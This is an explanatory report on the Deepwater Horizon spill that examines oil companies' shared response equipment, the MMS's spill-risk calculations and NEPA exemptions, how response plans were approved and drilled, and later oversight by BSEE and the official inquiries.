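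Shell's plan did not mention walruses, but Lois Capps, a California Democrat, objected to another passage. Shell had written that oil would accumulate on sand bars and barrier islands, and that this could be a "very helpful and cost-effective" way to collect it. Marvin Odum, the president of Shell Oil, agreed that oil washing up on barrier islands was clearly not helpful, but said the passage was about stopping the oil from spreading further and cleaning it up. That reading is plausible, but unlike a mention of walruses, the careless wording could mislead a responder about where to let oil collect.

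Even if BP had corrected all these errors, it would have recovered hardly any more oil. The skimmers would still have been searching for thin, scattered patches, and BP would still have had no capping stack ready. The errors are mainly evidence of how little care the companies took.

### One pool of equipment

The companies' dependence on the same equipment was a bigger problem than the copied text, and it would have remained even if each had written its own plan. All five relied on the Marine Spill Response Corporation (MSRC) for equipment. BP, Chevron, Shell and ExxonMobil also used the same contractor to organize oil removal. All five counted on the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant in Kiln, Mississippi.

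Sharing skimmers is efficient because large spills are rare, and a company that bought its own fleet would almost never use it. As long as only one company has a large spill at a time, all of them can honestly list the same skimmers in their plans.

If the shared equipment is inadequate, every plan that relies on it is too. BP estimated that each gallon of dispersant would disperse 18 gallons of oil. At that ratio, the stock at Kiln could have dispersed about 9,400 barrels of oil, or less than four hours of Macondo's flow at the start of the spill. Aircraft eventually sprayed about 44 times as much dispersant as Kiln held.

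Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat who led the committee's investigations, pointed out to Tillerson that ExxonMobil used the same contractors as BP, which was failing to deal with a flow then estimated at 40,000 barrels a day. He asked how ExxonMobil could handle its own worst case of about 166,000 barrels a day, roughly four times as much. Tillerson replied that "when these things happen, we are not well equipped to deal with them".

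A spill at one company's well also leaves less response equipment for the others. On 28 June, Waxman, Markey and Stupak wrote to the four other companies to ask what equipment each had left for another spill, in the Gulf or elsewhere, according to the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming's *Waxman, Markey, Stupak Question Oil Companies on Spill Response Plans* (2010). MSRC was using its equipment on BP's spill, and responders had moved equipment to the Gulf from the West Coast and Alaska.

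The concern was realistic. At the hearing, Mike Doyle, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said NOAA had told members that the administration could not handle a second spill at the same time. The government's six-month suspension of deepwater drilling made another deepwater blowout less likely, but existing platforms and pipelines were still operating.

The companies' calculated recovery capacity did not account for equipment already in use elsewhere, so a skimmer working at Macondo still counted in full toward Chevron's plan. A reviewer reading only Chevron's plan could not have noticed the problem, because the equipment existed and Chevron had a contract to use it. The reviewer would have had to read all the companies' plans together to find out how many spills the equipment could cover.

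### What the executives expected of their plans

Stupak asked the executives whether they would have been ready if the blowout had happened at one of their wells. Watson first said that Chevron would have stopped work before the accident. When Stupak insisted that the well in his question had already blown out, Watson said Chevron would activate its response plan. Tillerson gave the same answer. He said the plan would do what it was intended to do, "to the maximum extent practicable", the standard in the Oil Pollution Act.

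ExxonMobil had also told the committee in writing that it was prepared to meet all its commitments, including those for a worst-case scenario. Tillerson stood by this at the hearing, shortly before he admitted that the industry was not well equipped for such a spill. He reasoned that the permit did not guarantee that a company would contain all the oil or keep it off the shore. He said the plan included the worst-case scenario because the MMS and the Coast Guard required companies to calculate it using the agencies' methods.

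The two statements are consistent only if "prepared" means that ExxonMobil had done what the permit required. Tillerson thought a response that could prevent all damage would "probably never exist", and he was right that none can, but that is a very high standard. ExxonMobil could have admitted that it would not recover all the oil and still estimated how much it would recover. That estimate would have been far more informative than a worst-case figure and a list of equipment.

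Mulva was also frank. He called the response inadequate and said the industry needed better technology to contain a well at the seabed and keep oil on the water within a smaller area. McKay, the most positive, said the response had been "pretty effective" on the water and that the spill response plans had been its foundation. This is hard to accept given how little oil the skimmers collected. Steve Scalise, a Louisiana Republican, rejected it at the hearing, saying that officials in his state were spending more time fighting BP and the federal government than fighting the oil.

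Members of both parties criticized the plans. Joe Barton of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, agreed with Waxman that a 500-page "cookie-cutter" document was not an answer. He said the companies' plans amounted to "cross your fingers and hope a blowout preventer works", which he considered unacceptable. He disagreed with the Democrats mainly about the remedy, because he thought the companies had the expertise and the incentive to write a proper plan themselves. They already had that expertise when they filed the plans that mentioned walruses, but seeing what the spill was costing BP had presumably given them a stronger incentive.

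## How likely a large blowout was taken to be

In February 2009 BP told the MMS that a blowout at Macondo could release 162,000 barrels a day. In the same filing it said that an oil spill from a blowout was unlikely to have an impact. The filing could contain both statements because they fell under different laws. The Oil Pollution Act required operators to plan for a severe spill, however unlikely. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) required the MMS to study the foreseeable effects of drilling before approving it, and the agency thought a catastrophic spill too unlikely to count as foreseeable.

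NEPA allows three levels of review. An agency writes an environmental impact statement for an action that may do significant harm. If it isn't sure, it can write a shorter environmental assessment. For routine activities that it has already judged harmless as a class, it can apply a categorical exclusion and write neither.

### The spills the MMS studied

In April 2007 the MMS finished two impact statements, one for its national five-year leasing program and one for eleven lease sales in the western and central Gulf. That October it added an environmental assessment for Lease Sale 206, which included the Macondo block. *The 2010 Oil Spill* (Alexander 2011), a legal analysis for Congress, compared the spill sizes in these documents. The last column below shows the largest spill whose effects the MMS or BP considered.

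| Document | Date | Spill size |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year program, impact statement | April 2007 | 1,500 barrels from a platform, 4,600 from a pipeline |
| Eleven Gulf lease sales, impact statement | April 2007 | 4,600 barrels |
| Lease Sale 206, environmental assessment | October 2007 | No new analysis |
| MMS environmental review of BP's exploration plan | Spring 2009 | None |
| BP's exploration plan for Macondo | February 2009 | 162,000 barrels a day |

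Macondo released 4,600 barrels in less than two hours.

The MMS chose that size because past spills suggested it was the most likely for a spill above 1,000 barrels. But the most common size is a poor guide to the damage, because a few very large spills can account for most of the oil. BSEE's yearly figures show 36 Gulf spills of 200 barrels or more between 1964 and 1990, and a single spill in 1967 accounts for 43 percent of the oil.

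Assuming that a spill would be small, the MMS reasoned that a deepwater slick would break down before it reached the coast and would do little harm there. It also concluded that oil from a deepwater blowout would surface near the well, where ordinary cleanup methods would work. It based this conclusion on a Norwegian experiment in which researchers released oil and gas 844 meters down.

The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, reviewed the MMS's NEPA work after the spill. Its *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010) is slightly less critical than Alexander and acknowledges that the MMS considered spills above 10,000 barrels. But it found that none of the agency's environmental reviews included BP's figures of 162,000 and 300,000 barrels a day. *New NEPA procedures for offshore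 drilling* (2010), on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, called the agency's early spill analysis cursory and over-optimistic.

### How the MMS calculated the odds

The MMS described spills above 1,000 barrels as "low-probability events". A few pages later, it put the chance of at least one such spill from central Gulf leases at 69 to 86 percent over forty years. These statements are hard to reconcile without the calculation behind them. Ji, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Oil-Spill Risk Analysis*, the agency's own study, explain the method:

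expected number of spills = spills per billion barrels × billions of barrels produced

chance of at least one spill = 1 − e^(−expected number)

For spills of 1,000 barrels or more, the MMS used a rate of 0.13 spills per billion barrels for platforms, a category that included well blowouts, and 1.38 for pipelines. It expected a typical central Gulf lease sale to yield between 0.776 and 1.292 billion barrels. At the low end, the combined rate of 1.51 gives 1.17 expected spills and a 69 percent chance of at least one. At the high end, the chance is 86 percent. The agency's range appears to come from this calculation.

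Pipelines account for about nine-tenths of that risk. The rate for platform spills of 10,000 barrels or more was 0.05 per billion barrels, or a 4 to 6 percent chance for each sale.

That is fairly low for one sale, but the MMS was planning decades of drilling across the Gulf. It expected 11 to 13 spills of more than 10,000 barrels over forty years, including those from pipelines and tankers, and put the chance of at least one such spill at more than 99 percent. By the agency's rates, platforms would cause about one in eight of these, or one or two spills. According to Alexander, the MMS did not analyze the effects of any spill that large.

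### The exemption for Macondo

The next review was due when BP asked to drill, but the MMS used a categorical exclusion to exempt exploration and production plans in the central and western Gulf. Alexander traces the exclusion to guidelines from 1978, before the MMS existed, while the Council on Environmental Quality dates the exclusions used for Macondo to 1981 and 1986. The MMS did write environmental assessments for exploration plans in other regions, including the Arctic, and Lopez, a critic of the exclusion, called the Gulf process dangerously different.

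In the exclusion reviews of BP's plans, MMS staff checked for such things as shipwrecks and marine sanctuaries but prepared no analysis of blowouts or oil spills, because the agency had covered those at the leasing stage. Meanwhile, a different MMS office was comparing BP's worst-case figure with the company's response plan. The council dates the reviews of the original and revised plans to 4 March and 19 April 2009. Alexander, who had copies of the agency's forms, gives 15 April for the original plan and 3 April for an amended one.

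The agency also excluded BP's drilling permits from review. It approved the last one on 15 April 2010, the same day BP applied and five days before the blowout.

The exclusion had exceptions for "relatively untested deep water" and for "new or unusual technology". By 2009 companies had drilled thousands of wells in more than 1,000 feet of water, so the MMS could argue that deep water was no longer untested. However, Alexander notes that drilling in 3,000 to 5,000 feet began only in the late 1990s, and Macondo was at the deep end of that range. On its forms, the agency addressed the exceptions for archaeological sites and seabed communities but never explained why the others didn't apply.

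One justification given for the exclusion was that the law gave the MMS only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan. Thirty days is a short time to write an impact statement, but the agency wrote shorter assessments for other regions under the same deadline. The Interior Department suspended the exclusion for wells with subsea blowout preventers on 16 August 2010, pending a review.

BP's reassurance about a blowout, which cited "proven equipment and technology", was standard wording. Greenwire's *Industry Claims of 'Proven' Technology Went Unchallenged at MMS* (2010) found the same sentence in the plans for at least seven of the 36 deepwater operations then on the agency's list. At a Senate hearing, Lamar McKay of BP America was asked to reconcile this claim with the improvised work at Macondo. He replied that "we weren't expecting this" when the company filed the document.

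The blowout did not immediately change the practice. On 6 May 2010, while the Macondo well was still flowing, the MMS approved a BP plan for another deepwater well. BP gave a worst case of 184,000 barrels a day and wrote "information not required" in the section for a blowout scenario.

### Where the oil would go

BP's regional plan included some probabilities, such as a 21 percent chance in its exploratory-well scenario that oil would reach Plaquemines Parish, Louisiana, within 30 days. This figure assumes that a spill has already happened and does not measure how likely a blowout is.

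The figure matches a result from an MMS computer model, published for use in spill planning in *Oil-Spill Risk Analysis* (Ji, Johnson and colleagues, 2004). The researchers divided the Gulf into 75 launch areas containing 3,380 launch points, about six miles apart. From each point, the model released a hypothetical spill every day for nine years of wind and current data, or 3,240 spills per point. It moved each spill in half-hour steps until it touched land or 30 days had passed. The researchers then counted how many spills from each point reached each county within 3, 10 and 30 days. If 162 of a point's 3,240 spills reached a county within ten days, the ten-day probability was 5 percent.

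For the launch area that matches BP's figure, a simulated spill has a 4 percent chance of reaching Plaquemines within 3 days, 14 percent within 10 and 21 percent within 30. Each simulated spill stops at the first land it touches, so the chances for different counties can be added together. The 30-day chances total about 38 percent, so most simulated spills from this area reach no coast within a month.

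The researchers wrote that they had not considered the likelihood of a spill. The chance that oil both escapes and reaches Plaquemines is the chance that spilled oil would get there multiplied by the chance of a blowout. If a blowout had a one in 1,000 chance, the combined chance would be about one in 4,800.

Oil from Macondo reached Plaquemines. It also came ashore in Mississippi, Alabama and Florida, where the model's chance of contact from the same launch area is about 1 percent or less for each coastal county. In early July, Legal Planet's *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010) mentioned reports of tarballs from the spill at Galveston, Texas, where the model's figure is below half a percent. The post saw BP's low percentages for distant shores as a sign of over-optimism, and described them as the chance of contact "after 30 days of gushing".

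The 30 days are how long a single release drifts, but a well that flows for months keeps releasing new oil under new winds. Suppose conditions changed enough every ten days to give the oil a fresh 21 percent chance of reaching Plaquemines. Over Macondo's 87 days, or about nine such periods, the chance of at least one contact would be 1 − 0.79⁹, or 88 percent. The many counties with a 1 percent chance from one release would each have a 9 percent chance. These numbers are rough, and BP's scenario was for a different well, but they suggest that the widespread oiling was consistent with the model, because its percentages were for a much shorter release than Macondo's.

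In their 2007 study for the environmental reviews, Ji and colleagues counted only contacts within the first ten days, because a typical slick of 1,000 barrels or more would not last longer. That limit is reasonable for a single release, but a flowing well adds fresh oil every day.

### Earlier warnings

The clearest warning was Ixtoc I, the 1979 blowout in the Mexican part of the Gulf. According to Offshore Engineer's *OPA '90 and Deepwater Horizon* (2026), the circulation of drilling mud failed, and the explosion and fire that followed destroyed the rig. Crews pumped nearly 100,000 ball bearings into the well, which cut the flow by only about a third. Some of the oil reached Texas as tarballs.

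The MMS discussed the Ixtoc blowout in the 2007 impact statement when describing how oil affects birds, turtles and fish. It excluded the blowout from its probability calculations because the blowout had happened outside US waters.

In its own assessment from May 2000, the agency had also warned that controlling a deepwater blowout could be difficult and that the whole effort, including a relief well, might take up to 120 days. It called for more research on the consequences, but concluded that an undersea release was "a very low-probability event" and that none of the missing research was important enough to delay drilling. Researchers published several relevant studies over the next eight years. The 2007 reviews cited the Norwegian experiment but, according to the council, did not incorporate these studies.

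Greenwire found similar warnings in a 2000 assessment for a Shell deepwater project. According to the assessment, a deepwater blowout was more likely to occur at the seabed, where remotely operated equipment would struggle to control it. Much of the oil might never surface, and there were "few practical spill response options" for submerged oil. These warnings describe Macondo better than anything in the 2007 reviews. But one sentence, on the need for further investigation, is almost identical to one in the MMS assessment, so the two documents probably share a source and shouldn't count as independent warnings. In a later plan for another deepwater project, Shell simply said that spills were becoming less likely.

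The MMS counted about seven blowouts for every 1,000 wells started, and 21 percent of blowouts spilled oil or drilling fluid. Most losses of well control lasted about half a day. The agency was therefore relying on crews and equipment to keep stopping blowouts quickly, and it had some reason to doubt the equipment. In a 2004 report for the MMS, West Engineering Services wrote that the operators of some rigs had not considered issues critical to ensuring that the shear rams, the last-resort blades, would cut the pipe and seal the well.

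### The argument from a clean record

The case for ignoring a huge blowout has several weak points. The argument was roughly that the risk was negligible because no such blowout had happened in US waters for decades.

The MMS left the Ixtoc spill out of its record, although it happened in the Gulf of Mexico and was the best example of a large blowout. The agency calculated spills per barrel of US production, and a Mexican spill would not fit that ratio. But it could have added Mexico's production along with the spill, or considered Ixtoc separately.

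The agency also used only part of the American record. Its spill data went back to 1964, but it based its spill rates on data from 1985 to 1999, which it thought best represented current technology. That is a fair reason to discount old accidents, but the shorter period left out the two worst years in BSEE's figures, 1967 and 1970, when spills totaled about 244,000 barrels. BSEE's yearly table doesn't give causes, so it doesn't show how much of this came from blowouts. After the disaster, BOEM's *Update of Occurrence Rates for Offshore Oil Spills* used platform and pipeline data from 1964 through 2010.

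Then there is the question of how much deepwater drilling the record covered. Companies started 24,237 wells in the Gulf between 1971 and 1995, but only 901 of them, or 3.7 percent, were in more than 1,000 feet of water. By 2010 the total for deepwater wells had reached 3,754. That sounds like a lot, but a clean record proves less than it seems to. If an event has never happened in *n* independent trials, its true probability could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence:

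| Period | Deepwater wells | Highest risk per well consistent with no major blowout |
|---|---|---|
| To 1986, when the MMS listed the exclusion | At least 330 | About 1 in 110 |
| To 1995 | 901 | About 1 in 300 |
| To 2010, before Macondo | About 3,750 | About 1 in 1,250 |

From 1995 to 2010, companies drilled roughly 190 deepwater wells a year. At a risk of one in 1,250 per well, the Gulf would have a major deepwater blowout every six or seven years. The true risk was probably lower, but the record could not rule out one that high. The evidence was even weaker for wells as deep as Macondo.

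The argument also assumes that future wells will be like past ones, even though companies were moving into deeper water with more complex equipment. The agency measured risk by barrels produced, which obscured part of this change. An exploratory well produces no oil for sale, so drilling one adds no risk by that measure.

An analysis that leaves out huge blowouts because they are very unlikely can miss most of the expected damage. The MMS expected a typical central Gulf lease sale to lead to between 395 and 564 wells, and forecast that offshore spills would total 5,500 to 26,500 barrels over forty years. Suppose one well in 40,000 had a blowout as large as Macondo's, which is about a tenth of the rate in the deepwater record once Macondo is included. Such blowouts would add an average of 48,000 to 69,000 barrels per sale, more than the agency's entire forecast.

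### In defense of the MMS

The MMS had a decent case for its approach. No platform spill in the Gulf exceeded 10,000 barrels between 1985 and 1999, yet the agency still assumed that such spills would occur at a low rate. It wrote several long environmental reviews, and agencies can't study every conceivable accident at the same depth. Even the Council on Environmental Quality accepted that the risk from a single well was very low and might not merit additional analysis.

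The law also partly supported the agency. NEPA's regulations had required a worst-case analysis when important information was missing, but the council dropped that requirement in 1986. The replacement covered unlikely catastrophes only if there was credible scientific evidence about their effects. Opponents of an Alaskan lease sale had argued that the government should consider a spill of more than 100,000 barrels, citing the 1979 blowout in Mexican waters. A federal district court rejected this argument in 1983, ruling that an agency need not examine every conceivable situation, "no matter how remote or speculative".

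The argument about limited resources is persuasive for accidents nobody has seen or can estimate, but weaker for a blowout like Ixtoc, which had happened in the Gulf and left plenty of evidence about its effects. BP had already calculated a worst case for Macondo, and the MMS could have used one general analysis of a long deepwater blowout for hundreds of wells, without studying every possible disaster separately.

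The Alaskan case also supports the MMS less than it first appears to, because the appeals court upheld the decision in 1984 for a different reason. The court said the government could examine a very large spill later, when companies had surveyed their tracts and were closer to drilling. In the Gulf, the MMS skipped that later study, saying it had already covered spills at the leasing stage, where the largest spill it modeled was 4,600 barrels.

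## What the regulator's approval of a plan established

In 2010 BP had a government-approved response plan. The rules at the time (eCFR, October 2006) required a plan to show that the operator could respond quickly and effectively to any spill from its facilities. Approval therefore seemed to mean that the government had found BP could do this.

The MMS's procedure for approving plans mostly tested whether a plan was complete. Reviewers could check some of the plan's claims, and drills and inspections provided some evidence about whether the equipment it listed existed and worked. Very little in the process tested whether a response to a deepwater blowout would succeed.

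### What reviewers looked for

The MMS issued notices telling operators what it wanted from a regional plan. The latest before BP's 2009 revision was *Regional and Subregional Oil Spill Response Plans* (2006), which had replaced a 2002 notice of the same title. Both consist mainly of an outline. The 2006 outline has 22 sections and ten appendices, from an optional quick guide to a bibliography. Operators had to number every page, mark it with the date of its latest revision, and send a single copy of the plan to the plans section of the agency's New Orleans office, preferably on a CD-ROM with a linked index in the same order as the outline.

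A reviewer can use an outline like this to check quickly whether a section is missing, but judging whether the section is any good is much harder. Most sections required the operator to "discuss" or "describe" something, such as how it would find a spill, decide which beaches to protect or clean oiled birds. The MMS rarely explained what would make a discussion inadequate.

The appendix on worst-case discharges was more demanding. An operator with facilities across the Gulf had to choose at least one scenario within ten miles of the coast, one farther out and one for exploratory drilling from a mobile rig, which is why BP's plan had three. For each scenario, it had to provide:

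- the volume of oil, with the assumptions and calculations behind it
- the stretches of coast the oil might reach, according to the MMS's drift model, and the wildlife and other resources on the likeliest one
- the response equipment, its owners and its effective daily recovery capacity
- the people, vessels and storage needed to keep that equipment working
- six time estimates, covering everything from obtaining the equipment to deploying it at the spill

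Only the recovery capacity had to meet a numerical threshold, because the operator had to compare it with the size of the spill. The time estimates had no upper limit. BP had almost twice the recovery capacity it needed for its exploratory well, which a reviewer could have confirmed in seconds.

The MMS doesn't seem to have been very strict even about completeness. It had asked for the calculations behind each worst-case volume, but BP's summary of its exploratory-well scenario named the main inputs without giving their values. Unless BP sent the numbers separately, no reviewer could have reproduced the figure of 250,000 barrels a day. The MMS had also asked for a "current list" of outside experts, but BP's list included Peter Lutz, who had died about four years earlier.

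PEER had complained that BP left out weather and ocean conditions, but under the notice the MMS required these only in subregional plans, which covered smaller groups of leases near Florida.

After approval, an operator had to review its plan at least every two years and submit any revisions. If it found nothing to change, it only had to say so to the agency in writing. BP should have reviewed its plan at least twice between Lutz's death and the blowout, but the plan still named him.

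### Taking the operator's word

A plan can be complete and still contain false claims. Claims about contracts were the easiest to verify, since a reviewer could read the contracts. But the 2006 notice let operators either send copies or certify on company letterhead that the contracts existed. The MMS supplied the wording for this certification, in which the company stated that its contracts provided "immediate access to available personnel and/or equipment" around the clock.

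The word "available" weakens this statement considerably, because the statement would still be true if all of a contractor's skimmers were in use at another company's spill.

An operator could need more proof to work while the MMS reviewed its plan than to get the plan approved. To operate during the review, a company had to include verification from the contractors that they would provide the people and equipment, but its own signature was enough proof for approval.

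Self-certification was a reasonable way to establish that a contract existed, because lying to a federal agency is a crime and a large company has little reason to invent a contract it can easily buy. BP's contractors were real, and they turned up. But the procedure gave the MMS no information about what a contractor could do.

The MMS also allowed an operator to link to its contractors' websites instead of listing every skimmer and boom in the equipment inventory, as long as the sites gave the equipment's locations, types and capacities. This kept the inventory up to date and saved a lot of copying. It also meant that a contractor could change the inventory after the MMS had approved the plan.

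Checking everything else would have taken time. On *Oil Spill Response Plans*, a web page from after the spill, BSEE notes that many plans exceed 500 pages and that its staff must verify that the details are correct and current. At two minutes a page, BP's 580 pages would take about 19 hours to read, not counting time to call the telephone numbers or redo the arithmetic. That is about half a week's work for one person, which is not much for a plan that covered more than 500 lease blocks.

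### How Macondo inherited the approval

Every exploration plan had to include a response plan for the site or refer to an approved regional one. The MMS encouraged operators to use regional plans because it wanted to implement the requirement "in an expedient manner". This made some sense because BP would have used much the same contractors and equipment at any of its Gulf wells, and reviewers would have had to read much of the same text in hundreds of separate plans. But with a regional plan, nobody had to consider how BP would respond to a blowout at Macondo in particular.

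The MMS did not let an operator rely on its regional plan if Florida was an "affected State". The operator instead had to write a plan for the site or, with the agency's permission, a subregional plan. The subregional plan had to describe the prevailing and worst-case currents, the seasonal weather, and how these might make a spill harder to track. The agency let BP use its regional plan for Macondo, so it evidently did not count Florida as affected, though oil from the well later came ashore there.

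BP's certification in the Macondo exploration plan relied on the version of the regional plan that the MMS had approved in November 2008. Comparing the numbers was enough to confirm that Macondo's worst case was smaller than the regional plan's. But BP's only support for its claim that it could respond to the larger spill was the approved plan, including the plan's figure for total recovery capacity. The MMS never required BP to show that crews could keep up with any flow from a deepwater well.

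A reviewer in 2008 might reasonably have taken approval of the regional plan to confirm that BP had filed the right information and had enough rated equipment. A few months later, BP used that approval as evidence that it was ready for a blowout at a specific well, which was a stronger claim than the review could justify.

The certification would also have been very hard to disprove. BP promised a response only "to the maximum extent practicable", which allows for the limits of technology. If the available technology can recover only 3 percent of the oil, a company that recovers 3 percent may have done everything practicable. The qualification is fair in a legal duty, but a certification of readiness that relies on it leaves out the most important fact, how much oil can practicably be recovered.

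### Drills and equipment checks

Regulators could test a plan better through exercises than by reading it. An operator had to exercise its entire plan at least once every three years, although it could do this in parts. The current rules are in the eCFR's *Related Requirements for Outer Continental Shelf Facilities*. The MMS-era wording on deploying equipment, in the Code of Federal Regulations under the same title, is almost the same apart from the agency's name.

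| Exercise | How often | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Every year | Test the management team's organization, communication and decisions, using a scenario the team has not seen |
| Equipment stored on shore | Every year | Deploy and operate equipment, covering each type within three years |
| Equipment the regulator requires at the facility or on dedicated vessels | Twice a year | Deploy and operate equipment, covering each type every year |
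| Notification | Every year at each facility with a crew around the clock | Show that staff can quickly inform the person in charge of a response |

These exercises are useful but leave much untested. The operator must deploy each type of equipment but not every machine, so an operator that relied on 40 skimmers of four types could comply by operating four of them in three years. Crews must get the equipment working but need not recover any oil. The exercises must cover the worst-case discharge at some point in the three years, but a team can simulate it around a table.

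Under the current rules, operators must give BSEE 30 days' notice of most exercises so that its staff can attend, which also gives the company a month to make sure everything works. According to BSEE's *Exercise Compliance*, the bureau confirms that exercises took place by attending, reviewing the company's documents, or both, so some drills are checked only on paper.

The operator must inspect its response equipment every month and keep the records for two years. The regulator can require a performance test if the equipment has been modified or repaired after damage, or if its claimed capacity conflicts with other data.

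The capacity rules required evidence, from tests or real spills, only from operators that wanted credit for more than 20 percent of a skimmer's rating. Operators that accepted the standard 20 percent needed none, even though that figure tends to overestimate how much a skimmer will recover. The regulator's power to order a test could have corrected the estimate for a faulty skimmer, but it would not have helped much with the main problem at Macondo, where working skimmers couldn't find enough thick oil.

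The best evidence for the drills is how the response was organized. The MMS encouraged operators in 2002 to structure their management teams like a government incident command, and in 2006 it made this compulsory. Companies then had to rehearse with their teams every year. The U.S. Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review (ISPR)* (2011) found that this structure worked well at Macondo despite political pressure and confused communications. Many of the people interviewed said it had worked as intended. They may have been generous about their own performance, but thousands of people from BP and dozens of agencies managed to work together for months.

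The plan worked fairly well where the regulator had given specific instructions and companies had practiced. But they had not practiced capping a deepwater well, and BP's plan included no capping stack to deploy in a drill.

### The agency's other duties

The MMS had a financial interest in the plans it reviewed because it also collected the revenue from offshore leases, which AllGov's *Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (Minerals Management Service)* describes as one of the federal government's most important sources of income other than taxes. Rejecting a plan could delay drilling and therefore income. Both political parties had also criticized the agency for failing to collect all the royalties it was owed and for "ethical lapses". After the spill, investigators described systemic problems at the agency, which E&E News' *‘Exceedingly reckless’* summarizes as lax oversight, political pressure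 and cozy relationships with industry.

These problems could explain why a reviewer let the plan's reference to walruses stand. They explain the approval itself less well, because BP's plan met the government's requirements, as both the Coast Guard's review team and Judge Barbier concluded. A tougher reviewer might have sent the plan back for the missing calculations and a new list of experts. BP would have supplied both within weeks and received its approval, and the response in 2010 would have gone much the same way.

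The conflict of duties may have mattered more when the MMS was deciding what to require. An agency that depends on drilling has a reason to avoid rules that make drilling slower or more expensive, such as a requirement for capping stacks. But the MMS was not solely to blame for the standards, since other agencies and outside groups had also agreed to the 20 percent formula.

Lack of time does not explain much either. The 30-day deadline applied to exploration plans, but the MMS could take up to two years to review a response plan, and operators could drill in the meantime.

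A lack of expertise is a more plausible explanation, at least for the wildlife pages. In the 2006 notice, the MMS told operators to contact wildlife and other resource agencies when a spill threatened the coast, but made no provision for those agencies to read the plans beforehand. Almost any biologist from NOAA or the Fish and Wildlife Service would have noticed that the plan included protection for walruses, which do not live in the Gulf of Mexico.

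Splitting up the MMS removed the most obvious conflict, but did not necessarily distance the safety regulator from the industry. POGO, a watchdog group, reported in *Oil Spill Response Exercises Exposed Serious Vulnerabilities* that Scott Angelle, a later director of BSEE, gave oil and gas officials his personal cell phone number and encouraged them to use it for matters unrelated to business that they "don't want in the public record". Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that former investigators of the old system have warned that the 2026 merger could cause trouble for safety and environmental oversight.

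### The Coast Guard's part

The Coast Guard directs the federal response to a spill at sea, but operators sent their plans to the MMS. The Coast Guard officers who would have to work with BP's plan had no formal say in whether it was good enough. They contributed mainly through the government's area contingency plans, which every operator's plan had to be consistent with.

A company's plan could easily be consistent with these area plans because they were incomplete. The Coast Guard's review team found the Gulf's area plans inadequate for Macondo and possibly for smaller spills too. Some sections were still marked "To Be Developed" more than a decade after work on the plans began. The team also found that the plans left out worst-case discharges from offshore wells, and it called this omission unacceptable. A reviewer checking BP's exploratory-well scenario would therefore have found no equivalent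 in the government's plans for the same coast.

The Coast Guard may not have been a better reviewer. The team wrote that the Coast Guard's spill programs had "atrophied" over the previous decade, possibly because they were competing with its growing homeland security duties. A reorganization had combined spill response with law enforcement and search and rescue, and had put many people with little experience into spill jobs. Successful prevention had also made large spills rare, so fewer officers had ever worked on one, and it became easier to believe that the service needed fewer resources for them. Private companies had cut their spending on preparedness too.

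Still, it would have been useful for the Coast Guard, which had different duties, to review the plan also. It had no lease revenue to protect, and its officers would have had a strong personal interest in whether the plan worked. The review team wanted both agencies to be able to verify that operators had the trained people and equipment needed for a worst case.

### Oversight since 2010

BSEE now has separate procedures for reviewing plans, checking training and exercises, and verifying equipment, as set out in its *Oil Spill Preparedness Division Manual* (2015). This division is sensible because a reviewer can find a plan in order without having to claim that the skimmers work.

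The strongest of these checks is the unannounced exercise. BSEE staff arrive without warning, describe a hypothetical spill and watch what the company does. Because the company has had no time to prepare, the exercise shows whether its contractors answer the phone and whether the equipment is in the location listed in the plan. This tests the equipment much better than a written certificate does, but it can't show how much oil a response would recover, because no real oil is spilled.

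The MMS rules already provided for unannounced drills, and BSEE has been prompted several times to take them seriously. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *BSEE Has Opportunities To Help Industry Improve Oil Spill Preparedness* (2018) examined whether the bureau was doing its part to prepare the industry for spills and made eight recommendations. The same office checked on those recommendations in a 2022 inspection, *The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement Made Progress*, and was fairly positive.

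The next auditors were more critical. An audit of the spill preparedness program was under way when Miller, the BSEE official, gave a presentation in March 2026. The audit's first question, according to a slide in the presentation, was how far the bureau's review of response plans ensures that operators meet their obligations. GAO's report followed in November and found that BSEE had met its annual target for high-value unannounced exercises only once in seven years, and that the number of preparedness activities, which also include equipment checks, had fallen since 2019. These findings don't contradict the inspector general's, because a bureau can improve how it runs exercises and still run too few.

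BSEE officials gave GAO several reasons for the decline, including fewer response plans to oversee, different priorities and fewer staff. Having fewer plans is a good reason to do less work overall, but it does little to explain why BSEE missed some of its targets. BSEE had already reduced them, and they should have been easier to reach with fewer plans to cover. The loss of staff is a more convincing explanation, and GAO accepted it as part of the cause. The officials were probably right about different priorities too, but that only means the bureau had decided other things mattered more.

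With more staff, BSEE could run more exercises, but it would still judge plans by the 1997 rules. GAO concluded that these rules no longer match how the industry operates, which raises the risk that companies will be unprepared for a spill. BSEE has twice started to rewrite them since 2011 and has issued guidance in the meantime. The proposal that was stalled in May 2026 would add the lessons of Deepwater Horizon to the regulations. Until the department finishes it, an operator can still satisfy the rule on recovery capacity the way BP did in 2009.

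## What the official inquiries concluded

Two official inquiries into the response reported in January 2011, one to the President and one to the Coast Guard. Both concluded that neither BP nor the government had been ready for a deepwater blowout, despite BP's approved plan. They disagreed about how much of the system needed to change.

### The National Commission's findings

President Obama set up the National Commission on 22 May 2010 and asked it to find the causes of the disaster and recommend reforms. Former senator Bob Graham and William Reilly, who had run the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), led the seven-member commission, which had six months to do its work and no subpoena power.

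The commission's report, *Deep Water*, concluded that the blowout "could have been prevented". The commission traced it to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, and thought these showed risk management so poor that it cast doubt on safety throughout the industry. Graham and Reilly (2011), in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*, listed the mistakes for a House committee. They included the failed cement, the misread pressure test, and a procedure for removing drilling mud that the crew could have left in the well. Many of the riskier choices saved the companies time and money, though the commission did not claim to know whether that was the motive.

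The commission was just as critical of preparations for a spill. It wrote that government and industry had failed to anticipate the disaster, and that "even the response capacity indicated in industry's spill response plans did not exist". It blamed complacency. Deepwater oil was very profitable and there had been no recent crisis, so spending on safety and response did not keep pace with drilling.

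The government could not take over from BP because neither the MMS nor the Coast Guard had the expertise to supervise the company's work at the wellhead. That changed only when scientists from the national laboratories and the US Geological Survey joined the effort and made BP justify its choices.
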